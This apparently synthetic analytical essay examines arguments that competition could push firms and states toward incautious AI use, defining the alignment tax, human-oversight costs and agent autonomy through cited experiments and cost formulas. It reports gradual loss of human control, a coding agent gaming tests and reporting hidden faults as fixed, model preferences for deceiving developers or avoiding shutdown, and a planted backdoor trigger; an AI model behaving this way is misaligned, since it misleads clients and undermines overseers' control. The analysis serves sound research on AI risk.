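# Alignment tax, human-oversight cost and autonomy premium in arguments about AI competition

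## The argument that competition leads to AI catastrophe

The competition argument is that competition among companies and governments could lead to an AI catastrophe. Its proponents expect these organizations to hand AI systems more and more decisions, with less and less checking, because those that hold back will fall behind. They fear that people will eventually lose control of the economy and the state and be unable to regain it. Some think human extinction could follow.

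According to the competition argument, AI could lead to catastrophe even if no system turns on its makers. Better-known warnings center on a single system that does so, often after a period of deception. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI could leave humanity powerless "without any coordinated power-seeking" by the machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar gradual loss of power without a coup, in which each handover to AI looks sensible to the person who approves it because it saves time or money.

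### The argument step by step

1. Firms compete with one another for customers and investment, and states compete for wealth and military strength.
2. Using AI cautiously costs something that using it incautiously does not.
3. Competitors who pay this cost lose ground to those who do not, or else drop their caution to keep up.
4. The incautious way of using AI therefore spreads until almost every important firm and state has adopted it.
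5. Humans then lose control over their future, even if no AI system ever planned to take it from them.

Step 4 follows from the three before it. Step 5 is a separate claim and needs its own support.

Few people doubt that firms and states compete, but they can dispute how hard they compete and whether they could agree to stop competing over caution. A law that binds every firm in a market equally removes most of the disadvantage of obeying it. No authority can bind states in this way, and the military stakes are higher. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a modern force with AI would outmatch one without it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that each nation could insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, on the grounds that an enemy officer is still less dangerous than a machine that pursues military objectives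 without compassion. If such an agreement held, a state would lose nothing by keeping its own officers in charge, and step 3 would fail.

In step 3, caution can disappear in two ways. A careful firm may shrink until it closes, or its managers may copy a faster rival. Copying can make every firm less cautious without closing any of them, so a count of bankruptcies would miss it. Both processes take time, and a firm with loyal customers or a better product can bear an extra cost for years.

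The step from widespread use of AI to loss of control is probably the most contested part of the argument. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), by the research group AI Impacts, sets out a related argument that if AI systems make better decisions than people do, people will give them most decisions, and humans will lose control of the future. AI Impacts also lists the main objection, which applies here too. People do not generally lose power by owning software that far surpasses them, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. For example, a driver who lets a navigation program choose every turn still picks the destination.

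Kulveit and colleagues answer this by arguing that governments and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented, even if its AI systems obeyed every instruction. The disagreement is then about how much of humanity's present influence comes from being needed and how much from deliberate acts such as voting. No clean historical test exists, because every state so far has depended on human labor.

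### Selection outside biology

Steps 2 to 4 resemble an explanation by natural selection, and some proponents, among them Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, present them that way. Biologists use natural selection to explain how traits spread through a population, but the logic does not require living things. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Under the labels now common in writing about AI, they are:

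- **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ from one another.
- **Retention.** Offspring resemble their parents, so that variants which did well tend to have descendants that do well.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants survive and multiply faster than others.

When all three conditions hold, the variant that multiplies faster makes up a growing share of the population. Lewontin pointed out that offspring can resemble their parents through cultural inheritance as well as through genes. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria have more food than they can eat, the strain that divides faster will still eventually outnumber the other. Similarly, a careless firm could end up with most of a growing market without taking any clients from a careful one.

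American retailing in the 1990s met Lewontin's conditions. Shops differed in how their owners ran them, a chain could fit out its next branch much like its last, and productive stores replaced less productive ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, used data on individual stores and found that virtually all the growth in output per worker came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. The productivity gap between independent single shops that closed and new branches of large national chains played a disproportionate part. The industry changed a great deal in a decade without anyone planning the change for the industry as a whole.

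*Selection pressure* is the rate at which competition moves market share from one way of doing things to another because the second grows faster. It can be very weak. Suppose that careless firms hold a tenth of a market and grow by 10 percent a year, while careful firms grow by 8 percent. The careless firms would need about 240 years to reach nine tenths of the market. If the careless firms grew by 30 percent a year instead, they would need about 24. So the competition argument requires a cost of caution that is not just above zero but large enough to reshape a market before new technology, new laws or new customers change the conditions of competition.

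Selection pressure also depends on the environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, copy themselves. One mutant strand resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0, so the mutant's share rose quickly. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes and their shares stayed the same. Likewise, a cautious habit could ruin a firm whose customers pay for speed but do no harm to one whose customers don't care about speed.

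In the competition argument, ways of using AI spread among firms. (Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead model the AI systems themselves as lineages that copy, vary and compete with no intention to reproduce.) Firms use AI differently, tend to keep their habits and copy one another, so variation and retention are easy to grant. Differential fitness depends on step 2. Selection would not act on caution if it made no difference to a firm's success, and would spread caution if it helped, for example because clients left firms whose systems kept failing.

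### Three separate choices

A firm might use AI agents to maintain software for its clients. Unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers questions, an AI agent acts through software tools, for instance by editing files or running programs. When a client reports that its online shop charges the wrong sales tax at checkout, an agent finds the fault in the shop's code, corrects it, runs some automatic tests and puts the new version live. The firm's managers have to decide three things about how agents do this work.

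They choose, to begin with, which AI system to use, and systems differ in how well aligned they are. An aligned system tries to do what its users or developers intend. Alignment comes in degrees, and failures of it can be quite mundane. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls an early experiment at the software company StrongDM in which a coding agent, told to make its code pass some tests, began to take shortcuts. One way to pass a narrow test is to write a program that answers "true" whatever the input. In the tax example, a poorly aligned agent might hard-code the right tax for the one order the client complained about, and report the fault as fixed. (Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to whole economies and states, according to how far these satisfy what people want. The managers' choice concerns only the AI system.)

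The managers also decide whether an engineer must review and approve the agents' corrections before they reach the client's shop, or whether corrections go live as soon as the automatic tests pass. Real companies have done both. At the payments company Stripe, according to Stripe's *Minions*, more than 1,300 code changes a week contain no human-written code, and humans review them all. McCarthy's team at StrongDM adopted a rule that humans must neither write nor review code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* stresses that StrongDM makes security software, where one might expect the most review. The team's members write specifications, curate test scenarios and watch the scores. Dropping review brought some expenses of its own, because the team built replicas of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs to run thousands of scenarios an hour against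 them. Stripe and StrongDM sell different things to different customers, so comparing their profits would show little about what review is worth.

Finally, the agents' scope of action is the range of matters on which they may decide and act. It includes the length of an agent's task, the tools and money it can use, and how fast it may react to events. A narrow scope might cover small fixes like the sales tax correction, each an hour's work on a few files. A wide scope might cover whole projects, such as a three-week move of the shop to a new payment system, with the authority to rent servers, spend part of the client's budget and choose which old features to drop.

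People often call an AI system "autonomous" both when nobody checks its work and when it has a wide scope. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools may keep stopping to ask its user for feedback. Feng and colleagues call freedom from the user's involvement "autonomy" and the capacity to act "agency". In arguments about competition, it is clearer to keep "autonomy" for wide scope and to call work "unreviewed" when no human checks it. Feng and colleagues regard the user's involvement as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, since developers can require even a very able agent to consult its user before every action.

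The software firm can therefore combine these choices in any way. It could run a well-aligned system without review on small fixes, or put the same system on whole projects and have an engineer approve every change. It could also buy a less aligned system and review everything it does. With two options for each of the three choices, there are eight configurations. The choices still affect one another's costs and benefits. A manager has more reason to pay for review when the agents cut corners, and a reviewer who can read a ten-line correction in minutes may need days for a three-week project.

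Each choice can also put a firm at a different disadvantage. An aligned agent may take longer to fix a fault that a less aligned one would merely hide. Having engineers review code adds salaries and keeps clients waiting. If agents are limited to small fixes, large projects are left to slower human staff or to rival firms. Writers on AI competition tend to move between these disadvantages without saying so. Within one chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers with rigorous safety procedures will be slower than others, that AIs under more constraints will be less competitive, and that involving humans in decisions would slow AIs down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to those that cede substantial control to AI, but these companies can differ both in how much humans review and in how much the AI is allowed to do.

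When proponents of the argument write that caution costs something, they could mean the cost of using an aligned system, of paying people to review its work, or of keeping its scope narrow. Step 2 could be true of one of these costs and false of another.

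## The alignment tax

The alignment tax concerns only one of the software firm's three choices, which AI system to use. It is the performance, money or time the firm would lose by using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, with the rest of its practice unchanged. If the firm buys a better-aligned coding agent and in the same month starts paying engineers to approve the agent's changes, both decisions will affect its profits, but only the change of agent is relevant to the tax.

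### Origin of the term

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) would take longer to build than an unaligned one, because developers would have to write extra code, run extra tests and sometimes forgo the fastest method.

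Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco two years later, in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky in that talk, which was published as *Current work in AI alignment*. Christiano (2020) treats whether an AI tries to do what people want as a separate question from whether it is good at doing it. The tax appears when people have to trade one against the other. For example, a hospital might have to choose between a dependable diagnostic system and a more capable one that sometimes hides its mistakes. The tax on the dependable system is the capability the hospital gives up by choosing it.

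According to EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the tax. People can pay it, because someone persuades them to or because they all agree to. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making other algorithms easier to align. An agreement that everyone will pay the tax would defeat step 3 of the competition argument, much as a law binding every firm would, while reducing the tax would weaken step 2.

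Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, describe two extremes of the alignment tax. With "No Tax", aligning a system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning a system makes it useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall between the two.

Experimenters then took up the term. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell and colleagues (2021), was the first study of the tax, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In most of the experiments since, the "safety tax" has meant the points a language model loses on tests of general ability after its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. That is a much smaller subject than Christiano's, because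 a model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still report a software fault as fixed when it has only hidden it.

### Leike's three taxes and the price of a retry

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written around the end of 2022. A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the number of days it takes to turn a freshly trained model into one aligned well enough to release.

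Lost performance is hard to compare with lost money, so Leike proposed converting it into extra computing power. Suppose a model scores Z on a task before alignment and a lower Z′ afterwards. Its owner can often recover the difference by using more computing power when the model runs, for example by having it write several answers and keeping the best. If getting back to Z takes T percent more computing, the alignment tax is T percent. A model that always has to write two answers instead of one to get back to Z ("best-of-2") uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100 percent.

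Leike's other example contains a slip. A model needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of its tasks, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10 percent to get a tax of 40 percent. But the unaligned model also has to write one answer to each of those tasks, and the tax should count only the extra ones. In general, if a model needs *n* answers on a fraction *f* of its tasks and one answer on the rest, the average number of answers per task is

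(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × *n* = 1 + *f*(*n* − 1),

and the tax is *f*(*n* − 1). For best-of-2 on every task this gives 1 × 1, or 100 percent, as Leike has it. For best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks it gives 0.1 × 3, or 30 percent. Multiplying *f* by *n* instead would make the tax in the best-of-2 case 200 percent. Leike uses the "extra" convention elsewhere in the same post, where a tax of 1,000 percent turns an expense of 1 percent of a model's development cost into one of 11 percent. The slip would hardly matter if taxes this size were harmless, but Leike suspects that even 10 percent could be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily. The error is as big as that threshold.

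The exchange rate also has a limit, because retrying helps a model that sometimes gets the answer right but not one that has lost the ability altogether. Someone or something also has to pick the best of the four answers. If a person does, the expense counts as human oversight, not as part of the tax.

Leike's figures for the other two taxes are rough guesses from inside OpenAI. For InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model trained further to follow instructions, Leike put the development tax at 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model, and a developer pays it once per model, not with every answer. Time to deployment had dropped from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because the team could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect this to last, because developers will need new alignment methods once models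 do work that people struggle to judge.

Two years earlier, Kokotajlo (2020) drew a similar distinction in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, but in terms of how a system compares with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon. These categories nearly match Leike's, but his exchange rate lets an owner shift a loss from one category to another. A firm that accepts the weaker answers is less performance-competitive, while one that pays for retries instead is less cost-competitive.

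Kokotajlo argues that the kind of shortfall that matters depends on the kind of competition. If one AI project can improve its own system explosively and so gain a decisive advantage, being early matters most, and a project whose system is twice as good at half the price but 100 days late will lose. If AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay means almost nothing, and cost and performance decide the outcome. In a long political struggle among a few great powers, each wants the cleverest advisers and hardly cares what they cost. The argument that competition erodes caution firm by firm is closest to the gradual case, so it depends on alignment reducing performance or raising running costs, and a one-time delay would give it little support. Kokotajlo also notes that unaligned systems may gain little by cutting ethical corners, in which case the worry arises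 only where competition is extremely intense.

These writers tend to treat the tax as one number per system. Two October 2024 posts by Owen Cotton-Barratt, *Safety tax functions* and *AI safety tax dynamics*, instead treat it as a function of how capable the system is. The tax could be close to zero for a chatbot and large for a system more intelligent than its makers, so a measurement at one level of capability gives only one point on a curve whose shape nobody knows.

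### Unaligned compared with what?

A tax needs a baseline, and the word "unaligned" covers at least three.

Leike's baseline is the raw pretrained model, which has been trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text but not to help users. It may respond to a question with five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Against this baseline, the tax is often far below zero. People comparing answers to requests from OpenAI's customers preferred, on average, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 got worked examples in its instructions. Leike thinks that most customers would still choose InstructGPT if OpenAI used a lot of extra computing to improve the raw model's answers.

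That result is real, but it doesn't help the careful firm, because its rivals don't sell raw pretrained models. Even a rival with no scruples trains its model to follow instructions, because customers want that, but it leaves out whatever customers don't pay for. The second baseline is therefore a model trained only to be helpful, and most recent experiments use something like it.

The third baseline is a careless rival's actual product. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, which Leike counts as a performance tax. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. As Leike says, this is only a correlation. The products also differed in many other ways (anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home, for example), and a comparison of market shares attributes the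 effects of all those differences to alignment.

For the competition argument, the rival's product is ultimately the baseline that matters, because firms lose customers to rivals. But it is a poor baseline for measuring the alignment tax, because it can differ from the aligned model in other ways. A helpful-only twin, identical to the aligned model except for the alignment training, isolates the tax. It is therefore sensible to measure the tax against the twin, then ask separately how much of the gap between real products the tax explains.

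### Negative taxes

The alignment tax is negative when the aligned system is better, cheaper or faster than the unaligned one. This can happen because a system that tries to do what its user intends will often do more of what the user pays for, and an agent that never hides faults spares the firm complaints from clients who discover them later.

Some ways of defining the tax rule this out in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as the drop in reasoning performance or zero, whichever is larger:

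*T* = max(*J*(before) − *J*(after), 0),

where *J* is the model's average score on ordinary reasoning problems. A model that improves by three points during safety training then has a tax of zero. This is harmless for a single model but misleading in an average. If one model loses three points and another gains three, the true average tax is zero, and the clipped one is 1.5. A plain difference, which *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, avoids the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate model safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

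### Safety training and reasoning

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published losses. It studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Its main subject is s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had made by giving an ordinary model extra training in reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained this model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, once using SafeChain, where the model reasons at length before refusing, and once using their own DirectRefusal set, where a short, fixed thought precedes a flat refusal. They tested each version on three sets of hard science and mathematics questions and on 1,000 harmful prompts.

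| Version of the model | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost perfectly safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. The long refusals lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still answered nearly a third of harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that their result contradicts an earlier study by SafeChain's creators, which had reported gains on some reasoning tests.

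The averages are somewhat unreliable because one of the three tests, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions but counts as much as a test with 500. The AIME score fell from 40 to 30 percent after SafeChain training, a difference of three questions. The score on the 500-question test fell by about 4 points, which is a more believable estimate of how much SafeChain training reduces mathematical performance.

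SafeChain had mixed results on two other 32-billion-parameter models. It lowered the science test score of a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 by just 1 point. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the model's own way of thinking. SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by 8 points, and LIMO's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

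In Leike's terms, this experiment combined a large performance tax with a tiny development tax. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors. A careful developer would put in far more effort, and there is good evidence that the extra effort is worthwhile.

### Attempts to remove the loss

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins by explaining why safety training damages a model's other abilities. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction, given by the gradient, that most reduces the model's errors on the current examples. A step that makes the model better at refusing may also shift parameters that it needs for following instructions or recalling facts, making it worse at those tasks.

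Their remedy is to find those sensitive directions and keep out of them. Every few steps, the researchers compute the gradients for small sets of ordinary examples (100 to 200 per set were enough) and collect them, as perpendicular unit vectors, in the columns of a matrix *U*. They then take each safety gradient *g* and subtract the part of it that lies along those directions:

*g*′ = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*).

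The model learns only from what is left. For very small steps, this guarantees that errors on the ordinary examples do not rise. The researchers say the guarantee is local and approximate, because real steps are not infinitely small and the examples only roughly represent general ability.

They tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Their headline "average gain" rises from 34 to 43 percent on Qwen and from 20 to 33 percent on Llama, but it mixes safety scores with ability scores and so does not measure the tax directly. On a plain average of the six tests that do not measure safety, ordinary two-stage safety training lowers Qwen's score by 5.1 points and Llama's by 6.3. With the projection, the losses shrink to 1.9 and 1.4 points, and the models refuse harmful requests almost as reliably or slightly more so. Qwen recovers nearly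 everything on a test of following precise instructions (64.3 before safety training, 51.9 after, 64.0 with the projection), but on a broad test of knowledge it does a little worse with the projection than without.

The projection also lengthens training. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' timing comparison, a single stage of safety training took 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. The method in effect replaces much of a performance tax with a development tax. This is usually a good trade, because the longer training happens once, while the weaker answers would last for the life of the model.

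The *SAVeR²* method uses a similar projection, which acts only when a safety step would hurt reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the approach does not seem to be limited to small models. Because their definition clips the tax at zero, a result of "no tax" could also mean that reasoning improved.

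### The cost in different languages

An alignment tax that is small on average may be large for particular customers. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They asked 100 questions from each of three collections in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

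The baseline was the same four models with their ability to refuse removed. Researchers can do this in an open model by finding a single direction in the numbers passing through it that corresponds to refusal, and deleting it. Another model judged which version's answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the percentage of comparisons that the version without refusals wins. Native speakers compared about 100 pairs in each of three languages, and they agreed with the judge about nine times in ten when neither they nor the judge called a tie.

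Yoon and colleagues conclude that the safety cost is consistently higher for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. Their results support this for two of the four models. The cost was on average 19 points higher outside English for Google's Gemma 3 and 11 points higher for Qwen2.5, but about the same for Llama 3.3 and 10 points lower for Qwen3. Some of the gap for the first two models came from longer answers looking more helpful. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the gap shrank to 13 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen2.5.

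A safety cost of 50 percent means no tax, because a judge that saw no difference between the two versions would pick each half the time. The researchers make little use of this baseline. In English, the safety cost averaged over the three collections was about 50 percent for Llama, 28 for Qwen2.5 and 17 for Gemma. The judge usually preferred the aligned Gemma, in English and in the other languages, even on questions chosen to make it fail, which taken at face value is a negative tax.

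The aligned model's apparent advantage is probably too good to be true, because deleting refusal also does other damage. Gemma's average on a set of ordinary multilingual tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2, so the aligned model was competing with a weakened copy of itself. Yoon and colleagues built a cleaner pair by training two copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the same 60,000 examples, then giving one copy 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other 20,000 English safety examples. In English, the copy without safety training won 57.9 percent of contests, a modest positive tax. In the other four languages they could test, it won only 41.6 percent, a negative tax. Because the sign of the tax changed with both the baseline and the language, a firm that answers customers in Korean cannot infer its own tax from an English benchmark.

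### Aligning a model while it learns to read

Refusals are only a small part of alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model, when told that it is an AI assistant, prefers to deceive its developers, gather power or avoid being shut down. These preferences are closer to what worries people who fear a loss of control. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems face such temptations and behave well.

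On two-choice questions about these situations, the ordinary model picked the misaligned option 45 percent of the time and the model trained on the extra documents 9 percent. On questions the researchers had written no documents about, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. Both models then went through the same later training in following instructions and in safety, so the difference in their general ability is a fair estimate of how much the documents reduced it. Across seven tests of general ability, the ordinary model averaged 49 percent and the model that got the extra documents throughout its training averaged 45. Two other models got the documents only near the end of training, and both averaged 47.

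This is a tax of 2 to 4 points, though the estimate is uncertain. Training one such model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs and measure chance variation in the scores. On individual tests, the changes ranged from an 11-point loss in everyday physical reasoning to a 2-point gain in school mathematics. Developers who had tuned the original mix of text for several of these tests would expect almost any addition to lower the scores a little. The safety evidence is limited too, since choosing the good option on a two-choice question is much easier than behaving well through a week of unsupervised work.

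### Does the tax grow with the model?

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured a development tax, the amount of training needed to reach a fixed safety target, across models of increasing size. To keep the loss of ability nearly constant, Canale required each model's score on a broad knowledge test to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

The assumption is that training effort follows a power law, *B* = *aN*^α, in which *B* is the effort, *N* the number of parameters and *a* a constant. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model, and safety takes a shrinking share of the budget. If α is above 1, the share keeps growing. On seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale found an exponent of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated preferences for power, wealth or survival. At 0.48, a model twice as large needs about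 1.4 times the effort. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, the exponent was 0.89, too close to 1 to tell whether the share shrinks or grows. Canale also reanalyzed another team's data on hardening small text classifiers against attack and found an exponent of 0.60. That effort fell from about 0.3 percent of the computing used for pretraining at the smallest size to 0.03 percent at the largest.

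These encouraging exponents have two caveats. First, most of the advantage came from the smaller models, and among the larger ones the exponents rose toward 1. Second, the exponents leave out the effort of finding a fault, which may be most of the total effort when the fault is serious. Canale planted a hidden behavior in five of the models, a hostile reply set off by a secret trigger. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size, but when the defender did not, it survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

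### What small open models say about large closed ones

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, much weaker than the best commercial systems of late 2026, and they may overstate the tax. In older work that Canale reviews, training on human preferences lowered general test scores for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised them for models with 13 and 52 billion. Most of these small-model experiments also used crude training. Leike recounts that OpenAI removed most of InstructGPT's losses years ago by mixing ordinary text into the later stages of training, and a company whose revenue depends on reducing such losses will work harder at it than a university team with 1,000 examples.

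However, the tax may be larger than these tests suggest. They ask short questions with known answers, while the costs of alignment may show up mainly in long tasks, where an aligned agent stops to report a problem that an unaligned one would cover up. Stronger models may also need the new and more expensive methods that Leike expected. Benchmarks with loopholes, on the other hand, can overstate the tax, because an agent that cheats scores higher than an honest one, even though a client would rather have the honest agent.

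Outsiders cannot measure the alignment tax on the leading commercial systems, because the comparison that Yoon and colleagues used requires access to a model's parameters, which companies keep secret. The small-model results are good evidence that careless safety training can lower scores by several points and that researchers can recover most of the loss with modest effort, but they are weak evidence about the tax on a system able to run a company.

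### Misuse filters

Two decisions by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that the definition is hard to apply outside the laboratory. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) announced Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A customer whose legitimate request set off the safeguards got a worse answer than Fable 5 could have given.

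By Leike's reckoning this loss is a performance tax, like the one from the safeguards on DALL·E 2. But alignment concerns what a model tries to do, and the filter doesn't change that for Fable 5. Anthropic could eliminate the loss by removing the filter without changing the model, and a badly aligned model behind the same filter would still have the loss. The filter exists because some users have bad intentions, and a system that tried to satisfy every user would need it most. The loss is therefore better attributed to misuse prevention, and anyone who compares Fable 5 with a rival's unfiltered product should subtract it before calling the remaining gap an alignment tax.

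The cost could still affect competition because it could matter a great deal to some firms. It is roughly the share of a firm's requests that the filter diverts, multiplied by the share of their value that the weaker model loses. In an invented example, a firm that has 1 percent of its requests diverted and loses a fifth of their value is 0.2 percent worse off and may never notice. A firm that tests its clients' computer security might have 60 percent of its requests diverted. At the same loss per request, it would be 12 percent worse off and would have good reason to switch to another provider.

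### A delay before training

The other decision was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei (November 2026), the company's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

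Leike's time-to-deployment tax starts once a pretrained model exists, so read strictly, it excludes a pause before pretraining. That seems to be an accident of wording. If the purpose of the pause is to align the next model better, the weeks count as time spent on alignment, much as Yudkowsky's extra testing would. But only part of the delay counts, because some of it is for security, which includes protecting the model from theft, and a company would need that even if its model were perfectly aligned. Amodei did not say how the weeks divide between alignment and security.

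The six weeks and the 2 to 3 days measure different things. Six weeks is how long one company waited before one step of its work. The forecasters' figure of 2 to 3 days concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, and it is probably so much smaller because research continued during the wait. A third quantity is the sales and customers Anthropic loses to competitors if its next model comes out late. That could be close to six weeks' worth if the whole schedule slips, or almost nothing if the company uses the time to prepare a faster training run. A software firm that buys its agents from Anthropic does not bear this loss directly. It waits somewhat longer for a better agent, or it can buy one from another company.

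## What human review costs

The human-oversight cost is the net cost of having people review an AI system's decisions while the system and its tasks stay the same. It depends on whether the managers require an engineer to approve the agents' corrections before clients receive them. The cost is net because review also prevents losses. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on a sales tax correction costs the firm 15 minutes' pay, but may keep a client from overcharging its customers for a week.

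### The cost of reviewing one decision

A reviewer spends time on a decision, and the decision waits until the reviewer gets to it. Reviewers also overrule some decisions that were right. Against all this, the firm can set the value of the errors they catch. For one decision, the human-oversight cost is

*C* = *wt* + *hd* + (1 − *p*)*fG* − *pcL*,

where

- *w* is the value of an hour of the reviewer's time, and *t* is the number of hours the reviewer spends on the decision;
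- *h* is the loss from each hour of waiting, and *d* is the number of hours the decision waits;
- *p* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss each catch prevents, after paying for the repair;
- *f* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overrules, and *G* is the loss each time.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the software firm's agent gets 4 percent of corrections wrong, and the firm's engineers catch half of those.

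| Item | Calculation | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | $100 an hour × 0.25 hours | $25.00 |
| Waiting | $2 an hour × 4 hours | $8.00 |
| Good corrections rejected | 96% × 2% × $50 | $0.96 |
| Bad corrections caught | 4% × 50% × $1,000 | −$20.00 |
| **Net cost** | | **$13.96** |

Review costs this firm about $14 per correction, but the figure depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 8 percent of the agent's corrections were bad, review would save the firm about $6 per correction, making the human-oversight cost negative. Review would break even at an error rate of about 6.8 percent, and at 1 percent it would cost $29 per correction. The cost of review therefore rises as the agent improves, even if the reviewers work exactly as before, so a firm that pays an alignment tax for a more honest agent may see its human-oversight cost go up.

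The net cost of review to a firm also depends on who bears the loss from errors. If clients bear half the loss from a bad correction, catching one is worth only $500 to the firm, and review costs the firm $24 instead of $14. The competitive pressure to drop review then depends on the $24, although review costs the firm and its clients together only $14.

Rare disasters can turn review from a net loss into a net gain. Suppose that one correction in 100,000 would cause a loss of $10 million and that engineers would catch half of these. That adds $50 to the value of each review and turns a loss of $14 into a gain of $36. But a firm that makes 5,000 corrections a year would encounter one such correction every 20 years on average, so its managers could reasonably conclude from a decade of accounts that review loses money.

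### The ceiling on speed

The formula looks at decisions one at a time, so it misses what happens when reviewers run out of hours. Suppose a job takes one unit of time when people do all of it. AI then does most of the job *s* times faster, but a share *r* of the original work must still go at human speed, because a person has to read and approve the result. The job now takes *r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*, so the speed-up is

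*S* = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*).

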